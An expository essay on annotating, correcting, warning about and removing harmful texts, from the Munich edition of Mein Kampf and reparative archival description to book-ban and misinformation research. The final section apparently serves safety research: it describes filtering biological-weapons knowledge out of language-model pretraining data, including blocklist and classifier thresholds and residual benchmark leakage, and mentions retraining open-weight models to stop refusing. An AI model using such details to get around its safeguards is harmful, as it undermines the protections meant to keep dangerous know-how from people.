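Some Jewish leaders considered the quality of the notes irrelevant. JNS reports that Levi Salomon, of a Berlin organisation against antisemitism, asked, "Can you annotate the Devil?" Knobloch called the book a "guidebook for the Holocaust" and warned that publishing it would open a Pandora's box. Ronald Lauder, president of the World Jewish Congress, asked what survivors would think if they saw the book on the shelves of a German bookshop.

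Brechtken answered that the institute respected these feelings and shared the aim of fighting antisemitism, which he said required understanding and dismantling the text. Hartmann asked what the alternative was. With the copyright gone, other publishers might have flooded the market with bare reprints or editions with notes supporting Hitler. These are good answers to Knobloch's fear that the book would spread, but they do not meet Lauder's objection, because a note helps only those who read it, not a survivor who sees the cover in a shop window. Plöckinger acknowledges that finding *Mein Kampf* in a bookshop must be a horror for survivors, but he still prefers an annotated edition to leaving the text to the far right.

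Bahners finds the editors' reply to Knobloch condescending. In their introduction they call her judgement "psychologically comprehensible", which in his view treats her argument as a symptom of what she has suffered.

Jewish opinion was divided. Umbach reports that the Central Council of Jews in Germany welcomed the edition as a teaching tool. Stefan Kramer, then the council's general secretary, surprised Plöckinger by asking why the institute did not simply put it online. Kramer thought the disagreement was partly generational.

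### Sales, readers and classrooms

The institute planned to print 4,000 copies but had 15,000 orders before publication. The edition reached number one on *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list in April 2016, and by January 2017 the six-kilo, 59-euro set had sold about 85,000 copies. DW's *Critical edition of "Mein Kampf" set for sixth printing* (2017) quotes the institute's statement that the edition had led to no criminal complaints or far-right propaganda campaigns. This is mildly reassuring about Knobloch's prediction, but extremists already had the text, so they had little reason to campaign around a version full of objections to it.

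Schools were using *Mein Kampf* long before 2016. Most of the history textbooks approved in Bavaria already mentioned it or printed extracts. Baumgärtner's booklet came from the same state that had withdrawn its support for the edition. He suggests exercises in which pupils mark statements in Hitler's preface that the notes contradict, and he expects teachers to have one or two lessons at most for the book and Nazi ideology together. Benz calls the hopes for school use naive, and even Wirsching told DW that he had mixed feelings, because lessons built around Hitler could suggest that he alone was to blame.

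Some teachers find the edition useful. Plöckinger, who teaches in a secondary school, has heard from colleagues in eastern Germany whose pupils bring in old copies from their parents' or grandparents' houses. These teachers didn't use to know what to do, but now they can open the edition at the same page and show the class what is wrong with the text.

More than a decade before the edition appeared, researchers in Frankfurt filmed a lesson taught without such help that went badly. As Baumgärtner describes it, a teacher gave pupils extracts from *Mein Kampf* and a set task, hoping that they would come to condemn Hitler's racial theory by themselves. They summarised it instead. The teacher decided that they were falling for Hitler and ended up lecturing and scolding them. The pupils may only have been doing what the task asked, since summarising an argument is not the same as believing it.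 One lesson without the notes also doesn't show what would have happened with them.

Nobody seems to have measured what readers of the edition came to believe. Baumgärtner says that even finding out how schools use *Mein Kampf* would take an elaborate study. To test the notes directly, researchers could give some readers Hitler's enlistment story alone and others the same page with note 41, then ask both groups weeks later what happened in August 1914 and what they think of Hitler. Psychologists have run similar experiments, but with much shorter warnings and corrections.

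## How do archives and libraries correct offensive description?

The Munich historians left Hitler's words unchanged and added commentary around them. Archivists similarly keep most letters, photographs and minutes as their creators left them, however ugly. But nobody can read through thousands of boxes to find one letter, so archivists also write a *finding aid*, which describes what a collection contains and where to find it. They wrote the finding aid themselves, so they can revise it. When they revise it because it insults, misnames or leaves out people who appear in the records, they call the work *reparative description*.

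In its guide for editors, the University of North Carolina's Wilson Special Collections Library (2022) explains that staff change catalogue records and finding aids, but not the materials themselves. Under the American professional standard, the Society of American Archivists' *Describing Archives* (2020), archivists should not even change the order in which papers arrived without a compelling reason, and they must document whatever they do to the records. But they should keep revising descriptions as knowledge and values change.

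In practice, it is hard to separate the archivist's own words from other people's, because finding aids contain so much borrowed wording. Copying the title on a folder is quicker than writing a new one, so an offensive phrase may come from the archivist, from whoever kept the files, or from a dealer who once sold them. Staff at Stanford's special collections try to mark borrowed wording with quotation marks or an explanation, according to their *Statement on Potentially Harmful Language in Cataloging and Archival Description*. Many older finding aids have no such marks, so somebody has to work out where the wording came from.

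### Finding the problem passages

A revision usually starts with an audit. Gosselar (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Reparative Description at the University of Chicago*, ran a script over more than 1,600 finding aids to look for "red flag" terms. The list, adapted from one at the Getty Research Institute, included slurs, outdated medical words, "Mrs." and flattering adjectives. The script produced nearly 33,000 hits, about two-thirds of them irrelevant. For example, "psycho" matched "psychology", and "Indian" in the papers of the astrophysicist Chandrasekhar referred to people from South Asia. Gosselar left out LGBTQ terms, partly because "dyke" is a common surname and partly because some people have reclaimed the old insults. Archivists could start their review with the remaining 11,000 or so hits, but Gosselar warns that they cannot do the editing with "Find and Replace".

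Searching for words on a list is also a poor way to find what a description leaves out. One Wilson finding aid described a fraternity's photograph album from 1985–86 as showing members "in social settings". Some of the pictures show white students in blackface, probably at a Halloween party, and the revised description includes this. Another finding aid listed papers about "Cherokee Nation Migration". Its editors changed this to the forced removal of the Cherokee people and added the name "Trail of Tears". Neither old phrase contains a slur, and a reader would have to know the records or the history to see what was wrong.

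### Whose words are they?

Archivists have the most freedom to change wording that they or their predecessors introduced. The University of Toronto's archives service (UTARMS) covers this case in *When an archivist has described a record using an offensive term*. Under this rule, the archivist corrects the language, records what changed, who changed it and when, and stores the original finding aid in a folder for retired versions. The sample note mentions an outdated term for Indigenous people and an unnecessary reference to someone's immigration status.

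Wording that came from the creator needs more care. In 1972 the photographer Diana Mara Henry took a series of pictures at a Brooklyn school, and her captions gave its name at the time, the "School for the Retarded". An archivist at Harvard's Schlesinger Library put the school's present name, Brooklyn Occupational Training Center, in the title of the catalogue record and Henry's caption in the notes. She added a statement that the old term was part of the school's original name and that she had kept it to preserve the historical context. Schlesinger Library's *Examples of documenting inclusive and reparative work* explains that she kept the term because the photographer had used it, it belonged to an institution's name, and it helps to show how accepted terms have changed. Searchers can find the record under either name and can see that the archivist did not choose the offensive one.

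The University of Toronto's archives service, UTARMS, gives similar guidance in *When a record title includes an offensive term supplied by the creator*. Archivists should usually keep the creator's term, explain it, and add current terms so that people can find the file without typing the offensive one. They may remove a term only if this makes the record no harder to find or understand, and they must show where they removed it.

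Archives disagree most about slurs. In 2020 Wilson's archivists began replacing slurs in copied titles with "[racist slur]", but they kept "Negro" and "colored" because researchers need those words for context and searching. Houghton Library's *Case by case examples* describes another Harvard library where staff replace a slur for Indigenous women in ordinary description, but leave it in a work's formal title and add a note on the work's history. Harvard's Peabody Museum changed the titles it displays but kept the old terms in full transcriptions. Peabody Museum's *The Marshall IMLS Grant and Resources for Reparative Description* explains that researchers with an account can still read and search these transcriptions, while casual visitors will not come across the terms unexpectedly.

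Archivists at the New York City Municipal Archives kept the original folder titles in the files of the city's Commission on Human Rights and added current terms in brackets. A 1949 title, for example, now refers to discrimination against "Negro [Black] Homeless [Unhoused] Men". The resulting titles are clumsy to read. But according to NYC Municipal Archives' *NYC Commission on Human Rights, project update*, replacing the old words altogether would erase evidence of past harm.

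### Recording the change

A reader who compares an old printout of a finding aid with the current version should be able to learn why they differ. Archivists usually explain the changes in a processing note, whereas Ballantine gave readers of the school edition of *Fahrenheit 451* no explanation. In January 2023 Laura Peimer of the Schlesinger Library revised the finding aid for the Sybil Holiday Papers. In her note, she says she replaced "transvestite" with "crossdresser", removed one subject heading and added two others. The library did not keep the earlier version because readers could work out the old wording from the note. Peimer also added several passages to another finding aid about the gender and sexuality of the lawyer and activist Pauli Murray. The library kept the original of that one, and readers can ask to see it.

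That division is sensible, but it works only if the notes are specific. Some of the sample notes in Houghton Library's *Reparative Description Processing Information Note Template* give the new terms, such as "enslaved people", but describe the old ones only as racist. A historian studying how Harvard's archivists used to write about slavery would need the earlier version of the description, but the template says only that one "may be available".

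### Two years at Santa Cruz

*Reparative Archival Description Project Assessment Report* (Dundon and Norton, 2022) describes a search for offensive description at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Dundon and Norton are archivists. The library had 340 finding aids when they began in 2020. A student intern searched all of them for keywords and looked more closely at 18 that staff already suspected and at the ten most visited. The audit flagged 97 for review. After researching the wording, Dundon and Norton decided that only 50 needed changes.

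They dealt with slurs, outdated terms and racial labels first. On the advice of the Japanese American Citizens League, for example, they changed "Japanese American evacuation and relocation" to "Japanese American forced removal and incarceration". Later they turned to married women whom the finding aids identified only by their husbands' names, as in "Mrs. John Smith". A student assistant found the full names of about 100 women, visiting local cemeteries when online sources failed.

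Dundon and Norton each spent about 200 hours on the project over two years. Together, that is eight staff hours for every finding aid they revised. The total includes background reading, meetings and a public statement, but not the students' time. The revisions also required matching changes to 42 catalogue records and 272 records in the digital collections. Colleagues had agreed to make these changes but had not set a date.

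The two archivists had misgivings as well. They had given much of a project about fairness to an unpaid intern, which they say they hope to avoid in future. They also wondered whether they were improving descriptions of people who were already well documented instead of looking for neglected people in the collections or acquiring new records. The American standard gives this doubt some support, since archivists are supposed to give every collection a basic description before enhancing any.

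### What a general statement can do

Santa Cruz also published a statement on harmful language. It explains why offensive words appear in the library's descriptions, promises that staff will revise their own wording and add context to other people's, and gives an email address for complaints. For *Moving Beyond “…of its time”*, Kohn and McKinnon checked 138 large research libraries in the United States and Canada in 2021 and 2022 and found similar statements at 76.

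Such a statement covers a whole library, so readers cannot learn from it which folder contains a slur or who wrote it. Kohn and McKinnon classed 28 of the 76 statements as mere disclaimers, which only described the language as historical or a product of its time. A third of the statements contained no commitments, and only about a third had a date. They are also easy to miss because libraries mostly put them on the home page of a department or digital collection, while many readers arrive at a single record from a search engine. Kohn and McKinnon often could not find a statement until a librarian emailed them the link.

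They still think a broad statement is better than none, because staff can make it more specific later. That seems right when revision follows, but otherwise the library has apologised for its catalogue without changing it.

A warning on a particular file is more useful. Under UTARMS's *When the content of a record is offensive*, Toronto's archivists name the kind of content and attach the warning at the level where it applies. In one example, they warn researchers that a file contains homophobic hate mail sent to a professor. Archival folders have no covers or reviews, so researchers often have no other way of knowing what is inside.

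After people noticed photographs of blackface in its old yearbooks, Hollins University in Virginia removed those yearbooks from its digital archive until it could post a statement explaining them. Kohn and McKinnon report that the Society of American Archivists condemned the removal because readers need to see the yearbooks to hold the university to account for them. A yearbook is a record, not a description of one, so under the profession's own rule Hollins should have left the yearbooks online and added the explanation.

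### Why librarians distrust labels

Public librarians have a longer history of opposing labels, because people who want to keep books from readers often ask for them. The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems*, whose current text dates from May 2025, distinguishes labels that help people find things from "prejudicial" labels, which are meant to influence opinions or restrict access. A "mystery" sticker is therefore acceptable, but a sticker that marks a book as unsuitable for some readers is not, even if the librarian means well.

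The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* rejects even a librarian's proposal to add "contains mild violence" to the catalogue record of a graphic novel, on the grounds that people differ about what is offensive and no one person should judge for them.

Toronto's hate-mail warning would probably fail that test too, at least if the file were a library book. But without the words "content warning", the same sentence would be an ordinary description of the file, useful to a historian of homophobia. The association's objection is stronger against "mild", which is an opinion, than against a plain statement of what a file contains, and strongest against a label that leads to a locked cabinet or an age limit. Archivists who write warnings generally want people to keep using the files, although a warning could still put some readers off.

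The American Library Association takes a similar position to the archivists on changing the works themselves. Its 1973 policy against expurgation, given the blunter title *Censorship by Altering Library Resources* in June 2025, condemns obscuring words, gluing pages together, "adding commentary in the margins" or publishing changed language without the creator's approval, if the purpose is censorship. A librarian therefore should not write rebuttals in the library's copy of somebody else's book. The policy does not count against the Munich edition of *Mein Kampf*, because its notes are part of the work that a library buys. If a publisher later revises a book, librarians need not discard or edit the earlier version, and the association says they should sometimes keep it.

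The association defends original texts but wants the catalogue's subject headings reviewed regularly for bias and outdated language. Changing a heading can be slow because many libraries share those of the Library of Congress. Kohn and McKinnon cite the long, politicised effort to replace "illegal aliens", which ended with "noncitizens" and "unauthorized immigration".

### Is revision worth the trouble?

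The first argument for revision is respect. Someone looking for a grandparent in an archive should not have to read a needless insult that a cataloguer wrote decades ago. This is hard to dispute as a matter of courtesy, but there is little evidence about how much revised descriptions help. *Care Community and Collaboration* (2023), which proposes testing Princeton's finding aids with users, says that most writing on the subject stops at theory or at the first round of edits.

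The claim that correction helps people find material is easier to check. Wilson's portrait collection used to list Millie and Christine McKoy, conjoined twins born into slavery in North Carolina in 1851, as "Smith, Millie Christine", as if they were one person. Smith was the name of a family that enslaved them. The corrected entry gives both women their own surname and adds their stage names. Another photograph, once filed as "Salisbury: Streets", shows Joe Ballard, a local Black political leader, driving an ox cart. A search for Ballard could not have found it under the old title. Both new descriptions are also more accurate, so they help even researchers who don't care about offensive language.

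Revision can also make records harder to find. The old terms appear in the documents, and historians search for them. The software that Toronto uses gives a word in the title twice as much weight in search results as the same word in the summary of contents. Moving an outdated term from the title to the summary therefore lowers the record in the results for anyone who searches for that term.

Losing evidence is a serious concern when an archivist cuts a creator's words. Wilson's catalogue lists a magazine article about Charlie Scott, a Black basketball player at North Carolina. The article's long title quoted a student who cried "Charlie for God!" after Scott won a game with a last-second basket. It then quoted the same student five days later, after a defeat, using a slur to say that Black players "choke in the clutch". Wilson's editors removed the second quotation, so readers of the catalogue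 now see only a delighted fan. Replacing the slur with "[racist slur]", as the library usually does, would have spared readers the word and kept the contrast that gave the title its point.

Changing standards are a good reason to keep old versions of descriptions, but not a reason to leave the descriptions unrevised. "Negro" was once the respectful term, and some of today's replacements will look dated too. New York's bracketed "Unhoused" may become dated sooner than the "Homeless" beside it, but a later archivist could then change the bracket and still have the 1949 title.

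The harder objection is that correction takes too much staff time. At Santa Cruz's rate, an archive with Chicago's 1,600 finding aids would need roughly 1,900 staff hours, and it would have to redo some of the work as the language changed. With so little time, archivists would do best to start with entries like the McKoys' and Ballard's, where the old description makes people hard to find. They can add a note beside a dated word that everybody understands and revise it later.

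## What do human learners take from bans, warnings and corrections?

Publishers, historians and librarians have mostly argued about harmful texts from principle and individual cases. Economists and psychologists have tested the effects more directly, but each test covers only part of the question. A study of library loans measures behaviour, most research on content warnings measures feelings, and research on corrections measures beliefs. A method that affects one of these may not affect another.

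### The dispute over school libraries

In the United States, debate about removing material is now mainly about schools. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American Library Association counted 729 attempts to ban books from school and public libraries in 2021 and 1,269 in 2022. Many of the books, such as *Gender Queer* and *Out of Darkness*, deal with race, gender or sexuality. Parents started 34% of the bans, and pressure groups such as Moms for Liberty started 31%.

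Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a broad definition of "ban" from PEN America, a writers' organisation that opposes the bans. The definition includes withdrawing a book "either fully or partially", so a school that lets only its older pupils borrow a novel may appear in the same count as one that removes it completely.

Supporters of removal cite children's age and parents' authority. Children have to attend school, and their parents are not there to see what they read. Schools already choose books to suit their pupils' ages, so not offering eleven-year-olds a sexually explicit one looks like ordinary selection. They also point out that the Supreme Court has given school boards broad discretion. A warning or a note is little use to a child too young to understand it.

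These are good reasons for age limits and for letting parents refuse a book for their own child, but weaker reasons for removing it from the whole school, because other parents also have authority over their children and may want them to read it. Supporters of removal can reply that individual refusals are hard to enforce, since a child can read a forbidden book in the library without borrowing it.

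Opponents call the removals censorship and say they violate pupils' First Amendment rights. Many teachers would add that pupils will encounter slurs, violence and sex anyway, and that it is better to encounter them in a classroom, where an adult can explain the history and answer questions. But providing that context takes class time, which is why Gribben's correspondents had dropped *Huckleberry Finn*.

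The case for keeping a difficult book depends largely on whether it is assigned or only available in the school library. A teacher can guide pupils through an assigned book, but they can't easily decline it, so a parent's objection has more force. Nobody has to borrow a library book, but a pupil who does will probably read it alone. The argument for teaching difficult texts in context is therefore a weak defence of library books, which are what most of the recent bans concern.

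### Do bans make people read the book?

Banning a book might discourage people from reading it, or it might draw attention to it. The second possibility is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house led far more people to view it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how book bans affect borrowing, using monthly loan figures for 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022, which they obtained from a company that supplies libraries. They compared the 25 titles that schools and libraries banned most often with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often before the bans. After a title's first ban anywhere in the country, average loans of the 25 rose by 14.9%, while loans of the comparison books rose by 0.8%. After adjusting for differences between titles, states and months, the researchers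 estimated that a ban increased loans by 12% over the next six months. The banned books' sales ranks on Amazon also improved.

Publicity seems to explain the rise in loans. Loans increased for titles that got a lot of attention on Twitter but hardly changed for the rest, and only little-known authors gained readers. Loans of the 25 titles rose by about 11% even in states without any bans.

The researchers found no measurable change for the 443 banned titles outside the top 25. School districts had mostly banned these in large batches, so each title got little attention of its own. Across all 468 titles, the average rise was under 2%.

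The 12% figure may be a little high even for the famous titles. The researchers chose the 25 titles by counting bans over a whole year, and a book that gained readers after its first ban probably gained objectors too, so some titles may be on the list partly because they became popular.

The supplier's figures do not separate children from adults, so the researchers also looked at records from the Seattle Public Library, which include borrowers' age groups. After bans elsewhere in the country, children in Seattle borrowed the banned titles about a fifth more, relative to comparison books. The increase came from children who had not borrowed anything about race or gender identity in the first half of 2021. Like the pupils in Irvine who tried to read the words under the ink, they may have become curious because somebody had objected.

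But the children in Seattle could still get the books. The national figures cover whole states, so they don't show what happened at the schools that imposed the bans. A pupil whose school removes *Gender Queer*, and who can't afford a copy and has no other library nearby, may well never read it. A school board that cares only about its own pupils could be getting what it wants, even as readers elsewhere hear of the book for the first time. Loan figures also don't measure what borrowers thought of the books or whether they finished them.

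### Do content warnings reduce distress?

A content warning, or trigger warning, is a notice that upsetting material is coming, like the Toronto archivists' note about hate mail. Advocates say such warnings let people prepare themselves or stay away. Some also value the sense of control a warning gives, according to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental-health research. Critics say warnings teach people to fear and avoid the material, whereas effective treatments for trauma usually do the opposite.

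Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2024) combined the results of 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*. They left out general ratings such as PG-13, from which viewers can't tell what to expect. The studies measured how people felt between the warning and the material, how they felt afterwards, whether they avoided the material, and how well they understood it.

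People who got a warning felt worse while they waited to see the material. Once they saw it, they were about as distressed as people who had got no warning, and they understood it about as well. In most comparisons a warning made no difference to whether people avoided the upsetting item, and in some it made them more likely to choose it. SciTechDaily, reporting on the paper, mentions a possible "forbidden fruit" effect, which would be similar to what happened to the 25 banned books, but on a smaller scale.

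*Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful at Reducing Negative Affect, Intrusive Thoughts, and Avoidance* (2019) reports experiments in which people felt similar distress, had similar numbers of intrusive thoughts and showed similar avoidance whether or not they had seen a warning. The results were much the same among people with a history of trauma, which gives little support to the idea that warnings help people with painful memories even if they don't help anyone else.

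A likely reason for these results is that a warning tells people they may be upset without telling them what to do about it. Bridgland is studying whether training in managing emotions would help people use the warning, according to *Caution*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science.

The experiments on warnings have limits that matter for archives and classrooms. Life in Mind, an Australian mental-health website, notes that the studies measured people at a single point in time. The participants had also agreed to take part, so the people most determined to avoid such material may never have signed up. A historian who learns on Monday that a folder contains hate mail can leave it until Thursday or ask a colleague to come along. An experiment that shows the material a minute after the warning cannot detect the benefit of having time to prepare.

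The findings are a reason not to promise readers that a warning will make them feel better, but they don't weaken the case for telling readers what the material contains. They also have no bearing on belief, because a content warning does not dispute anything in the material. Evidence on whether a label can stop people from believing a claim has to come from labels that call the claim false.

### What happens to a label that only says "false"?

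Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed American adults 15 news headlines with photographs. Twelve were true, and Grady had made up the other three. One made-up headline would please Democrats, one would please Republicans, and one was neutral.

All participants learned that the made-up headlines were false, but at different times. One group had to click through a warning that covered the headline before reading it. Another group saw the warning directly below the headline. The last group read the headline, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, and then learned that the story was "entirely made up and false". No group was told why the story was false or how anyone knew.

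At first the warnings worked well. People who saw a warning before rating the false headlines rated them lower than people who rated them before any warning, by about 1.3 points when the story suited their politics and 0.7 points when it did not. People's usual preference for news that suits their politics almost disappeared. The warnings did not make people more suspicious of the true headlines, which is a common worry about them.

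Two weeks later the researchers showed the headlines again without warnings. Among the 418 people who completed both sessions, belief in the false stories had risen again, especially in those that suited their politics. At the end, participants judged an average of 1.36 of the three false stories to be true. People who had seen the warning first did no better than those who had learned the truth after rating the story, and only slightly better than those who had seen the label underneath.

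Every group in the experiment got a warning, so the results show that the benefit shrank, but not that it vanished. People who were never warned might have believed the stories even more by then. Still, a reader who once knew a story was invented and now thinks it is true has learned little from the label.

### The sleeper effect

Psychologists have studied this kind of relapse since the Second World War. Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed some American soldiers an army propaganda film, then compared their opinions with those of soldiers who had not seen it, either five days or nine weeks later. The difference was larger after nine weeks, which Hovland's team called a *sleeper effect*. The term now refers to a message becoming more persuasive over time because something that discredited it, such as an untrustworthy source or a disclaimer, loses its effect.

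Hovland first thought that people forget the source. But in later experiments, people could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked. He and Walter Weiss then proposed that the link between message and source weakens, so that the argument comes to mind without the reason to doubt it. Later researchers, led by Anthony Pratkanis and Anthony Greenwald, argued that the message and the disclaimer lose influence at different speeds.

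Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets and found that, on average, discredited messages did not become more persuasive over time. People who had read a discredited message moved towards it by 0.08 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, but so did people who had read no message at all. Those who had read the message from a credible source moved away from it by about 0.2, so the difference in persuasiveness between credible and discredited messages shrank.

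Discredited messages gain influence over time only when the message is persuasive and the disclaimer is strong enough to cancel its influence at first. The increase was larger when the disclaimer came after the message and when readers had the ability or motivation to think about the arguments.

In one of Pratkanis's experiments, it mattered whether a disclaimer came before or after the argument. His team had students read a 1,000-word argument against a four-day working week, followed by a disclaimer and a remark designed to put readers off. Immediately afterwards, the argument had no effect on opinion. By a later test, opinion had shifted towards it by 0.30 standard deviations. When the disclaimer came first, opinion moved 0.08 standard deviations the other way, too little to distinguish from no change.

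If an editor prints a harmful essay in full and rebuts it in an afterword, a conscientious reader will follow the argument closely and reach the rebuttal last. Those conditions favour a sleeper effect. A preface would be safer, but it might not be enough, because Grady and colleagues expected the effect of a warning before a headline to last, and it did not. Their headlines contained hardly any argument, though, so forgetting may work differently with a long essay.

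Reminders may help more than the order does. In a 1953 experiment included in the analysis, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the untrustworthy source just before the later test. Agreement with the message fell by 0.21 in that group and rose by 0.11 among those who got no reminder. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction the theory predicts. Notes printed beside the text, as in the Munich *Mein Kampf*, remind readers each time they open the page, but not when they quote Hitler from memory a year later.

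### Explaining why a claim is wrong

A bare label gives readers only the word "false" to remember, and they may forget even that. A *refutation text* states a common false belief, says that it is wrong, and then gives the correct account, usually with an explanation. A refutation of Beeton's remedy might say that many parents once trusted powders containing mercury to help a convulsing baby, that they were mistaken, and that mercury is a poison which caused some of the illness they were trying to cure.

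Psychologists who study texts that state a false belief and then correct it think the texts work because they repeat the belief. On one account, people never quite erase what they have learned, so a new idea has to compete with the old one whenever the subject comes up. A reader who has both in mind can see that they conflict and why the new one is better. Someone who reads only the correct explanation may remember it without noticing that it contradicts what they already think.

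In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text, which raises a false belief and rejects it, with an ordinary text about the same science, so any difference should come mainly from the refutation. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on accurate beliefs, which means the average one would do better than about 64% of readers of the ordinary text. False beliefs fell by a similar amount.

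That is a respectable effect for a change that may take only a few extra sentences. The effect varies so much, though, that the researchers estimate a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate disadvantage (−0.53) to a very large benefit (1.26). None of the features of the texts, readers and settings they examined explained the variation.

The effect on feelings and attitudes was much less clear. Danielson and colleagues found no reliable change in positive emotions, negative emotions or attitudes, although only seven studies had measured each. Readers can apparently accept a correction without changing their attitudes, which lends some support to Bahners's doubt that notes could make *Mein Kampf* harmless.

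How long the new knowledge lasts is uncertain. One study in the field found that refutation texts still had an advantage after six months, but in another, on myths about autism, the benefit faded. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* describes three experiments in which people read a refutation and then a different text that reminded them of the old misconception. When the second text came soon after, the misconception interfered less with their reading. After a longer gap, they could no longer apply what they had learned.

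These results and those of Grady and colleagues don't prove that explanations outlast labels, because the two sets of studies differ in too many ways. Refutation texts mostly dealt with school science, where few readers have a stake in the false belief, and the headlines dealt with party politics. Explanations may well last longer, and other researchers have recommended giving people a reason or an alternative account when correcting a falsehood. A fair test would compare explanations and labels on the same false claim.

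### Corrected readers and readers who never saw the claim

Researchers disagree about how to combine the results of studies on corrections. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), part of this dispute, argues that two effects must be kept separate. The correction effect is how far belief falls when people receive a correction, and the persistence of misinformation is how much of the false belief remains afterwards. A correction can greatly reduce belief in a false claim and still leave people more misinformed than if they had never encountered it.

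An editor choosing between annotation and removal should consider whether a claim still influences readers after it has been corrected, because removal could keep some of them from ever seeing it. If the influence persists, removal has an advantage over even a very good note, but only with readers who would not have met the claim elsewhere. Refutations are written for people who already believe the claim, and someone who believes that teething causes convulsions will go on believing it after reading a book with that chapter cut out.

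## Does a model that never reads dangerous material stay ignorant of it?

A school board can remove a novel from its shelves, but pupils may still find it in a public library or a shop. Developers of language models have much more control because they choose all the text used in pretraining. Thoroughly removing a subject from that text should therefore leave a model ignorant of it. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published a large test of this idea. They trained several models on nearly the same text, with and without pages related to biological weapons, compared what the models knew, and then tried to teach the missing knowledge to the models that lacked it.

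EleutherAI, a non-profit group, did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers were mainly interested in open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, and any user can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. Missing knowledge should be harder to get around than a refusal. In a post on EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues argue that even a model that agrees to every request can give a would-be bomber little help if it never learned how to build a bomb.

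### What the filter removed

The filter began with 24,453 scientific papers collected for WMDP-Bio, a test of proxy knowledge about biological weapons, as examples of what a safe model should not know. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and check each term's relevance. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the collected papers rather than in papers on general biology. This left a *blocklist* of 6,178 terms.

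The blocklist flagged a page if it contained at least two blocked terms. The list was broad: a random sample of 100 terms includes the names of many viruses, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". In a trial on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The trial documents were rich in biology, so the share of false alarms on ordinary web pages was probably higher. Nobody measured it, because that would have required labelling a great many pages. Two-thirds of the hits from the archivists' script at Chicago were also irrelevant, but there a person could check each hit before changing anything.

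To recheck flagged pages, the researchers trained a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a text is to contain proxy knowledge, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Since dangerous knowledge on the web may not look like a journal article, they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and more readable articles, and added these to the training examples. They kept a flagged page only if the classifier's estimate was about 1% or lower for every part of the page.

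The *strong filter* used only the blocklist and removed every page with two blocked terms. In the main stage of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, it removed 8.42% of the documents, or roughly 35 million out of 410 million. In the final stage, which covered 50 billion tokens, it removed 9.36% of the documents. Half of that final stage was web pages, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions.

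The *weak filter* differed only in the final stage, after the first 500 billion tokens, when the classifier reviewed the flagged documents. This reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in total. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The classifier made some odd mistakes. Random samples of what it rejected include a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting C# code from copying, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier because it was trained only on English, and they say the rate of false alarms is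 probably high. A model loses little without the basketball article, but the samples also include a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics and a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, topics a medical student might well ask about.

### An exam that rewards guessing

The 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio cover background subjects such as virology, the genetic modification of viruses and the history of biological weapons. The ordinary score on this test is misleading, because a model could do fairly well without knowing any of the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, perhaps because the question writers put more detail and qualification into the correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models the four options without the question. These models scored between 50% and 55%, while the study's own unfiltered model, which did see the questions, scored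 53%.

The researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly without seeing them, which left 868. For the second, they never showed the model the options side by side. They put each answer after the question separately and calculated how probable the model found it. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, the score is

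$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length stops long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The model cannot compare the options, so it gets no help from one that looks out of place. This method cannot handle options such as "all of the above", so the researchers excluded 197 questions and kept 1,076.

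The table below shows the results for four of the models. Random guessing would score 25% on both stricter tests. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages its score with those from three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training text | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
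| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored answers separately, filtering brought the models down to the level of guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered one 9 points above, so this filtering removed only half of the advantage. The blog post describes the filtered models as close to random chance, which is accurate for the separately scored answers but understates the multiple-choice scores. The remaining 9 points could come from general biology knowledge, which helps a model rule out silly options, or from clues that the screening missed.

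The differences between the filters are too small to rank them, because with 868 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two. But using the classifier throughout reduced the model's proxy knowledge about as much as using the blocklist alone, which suggests that the strong filter removed many pages unnecessarily.

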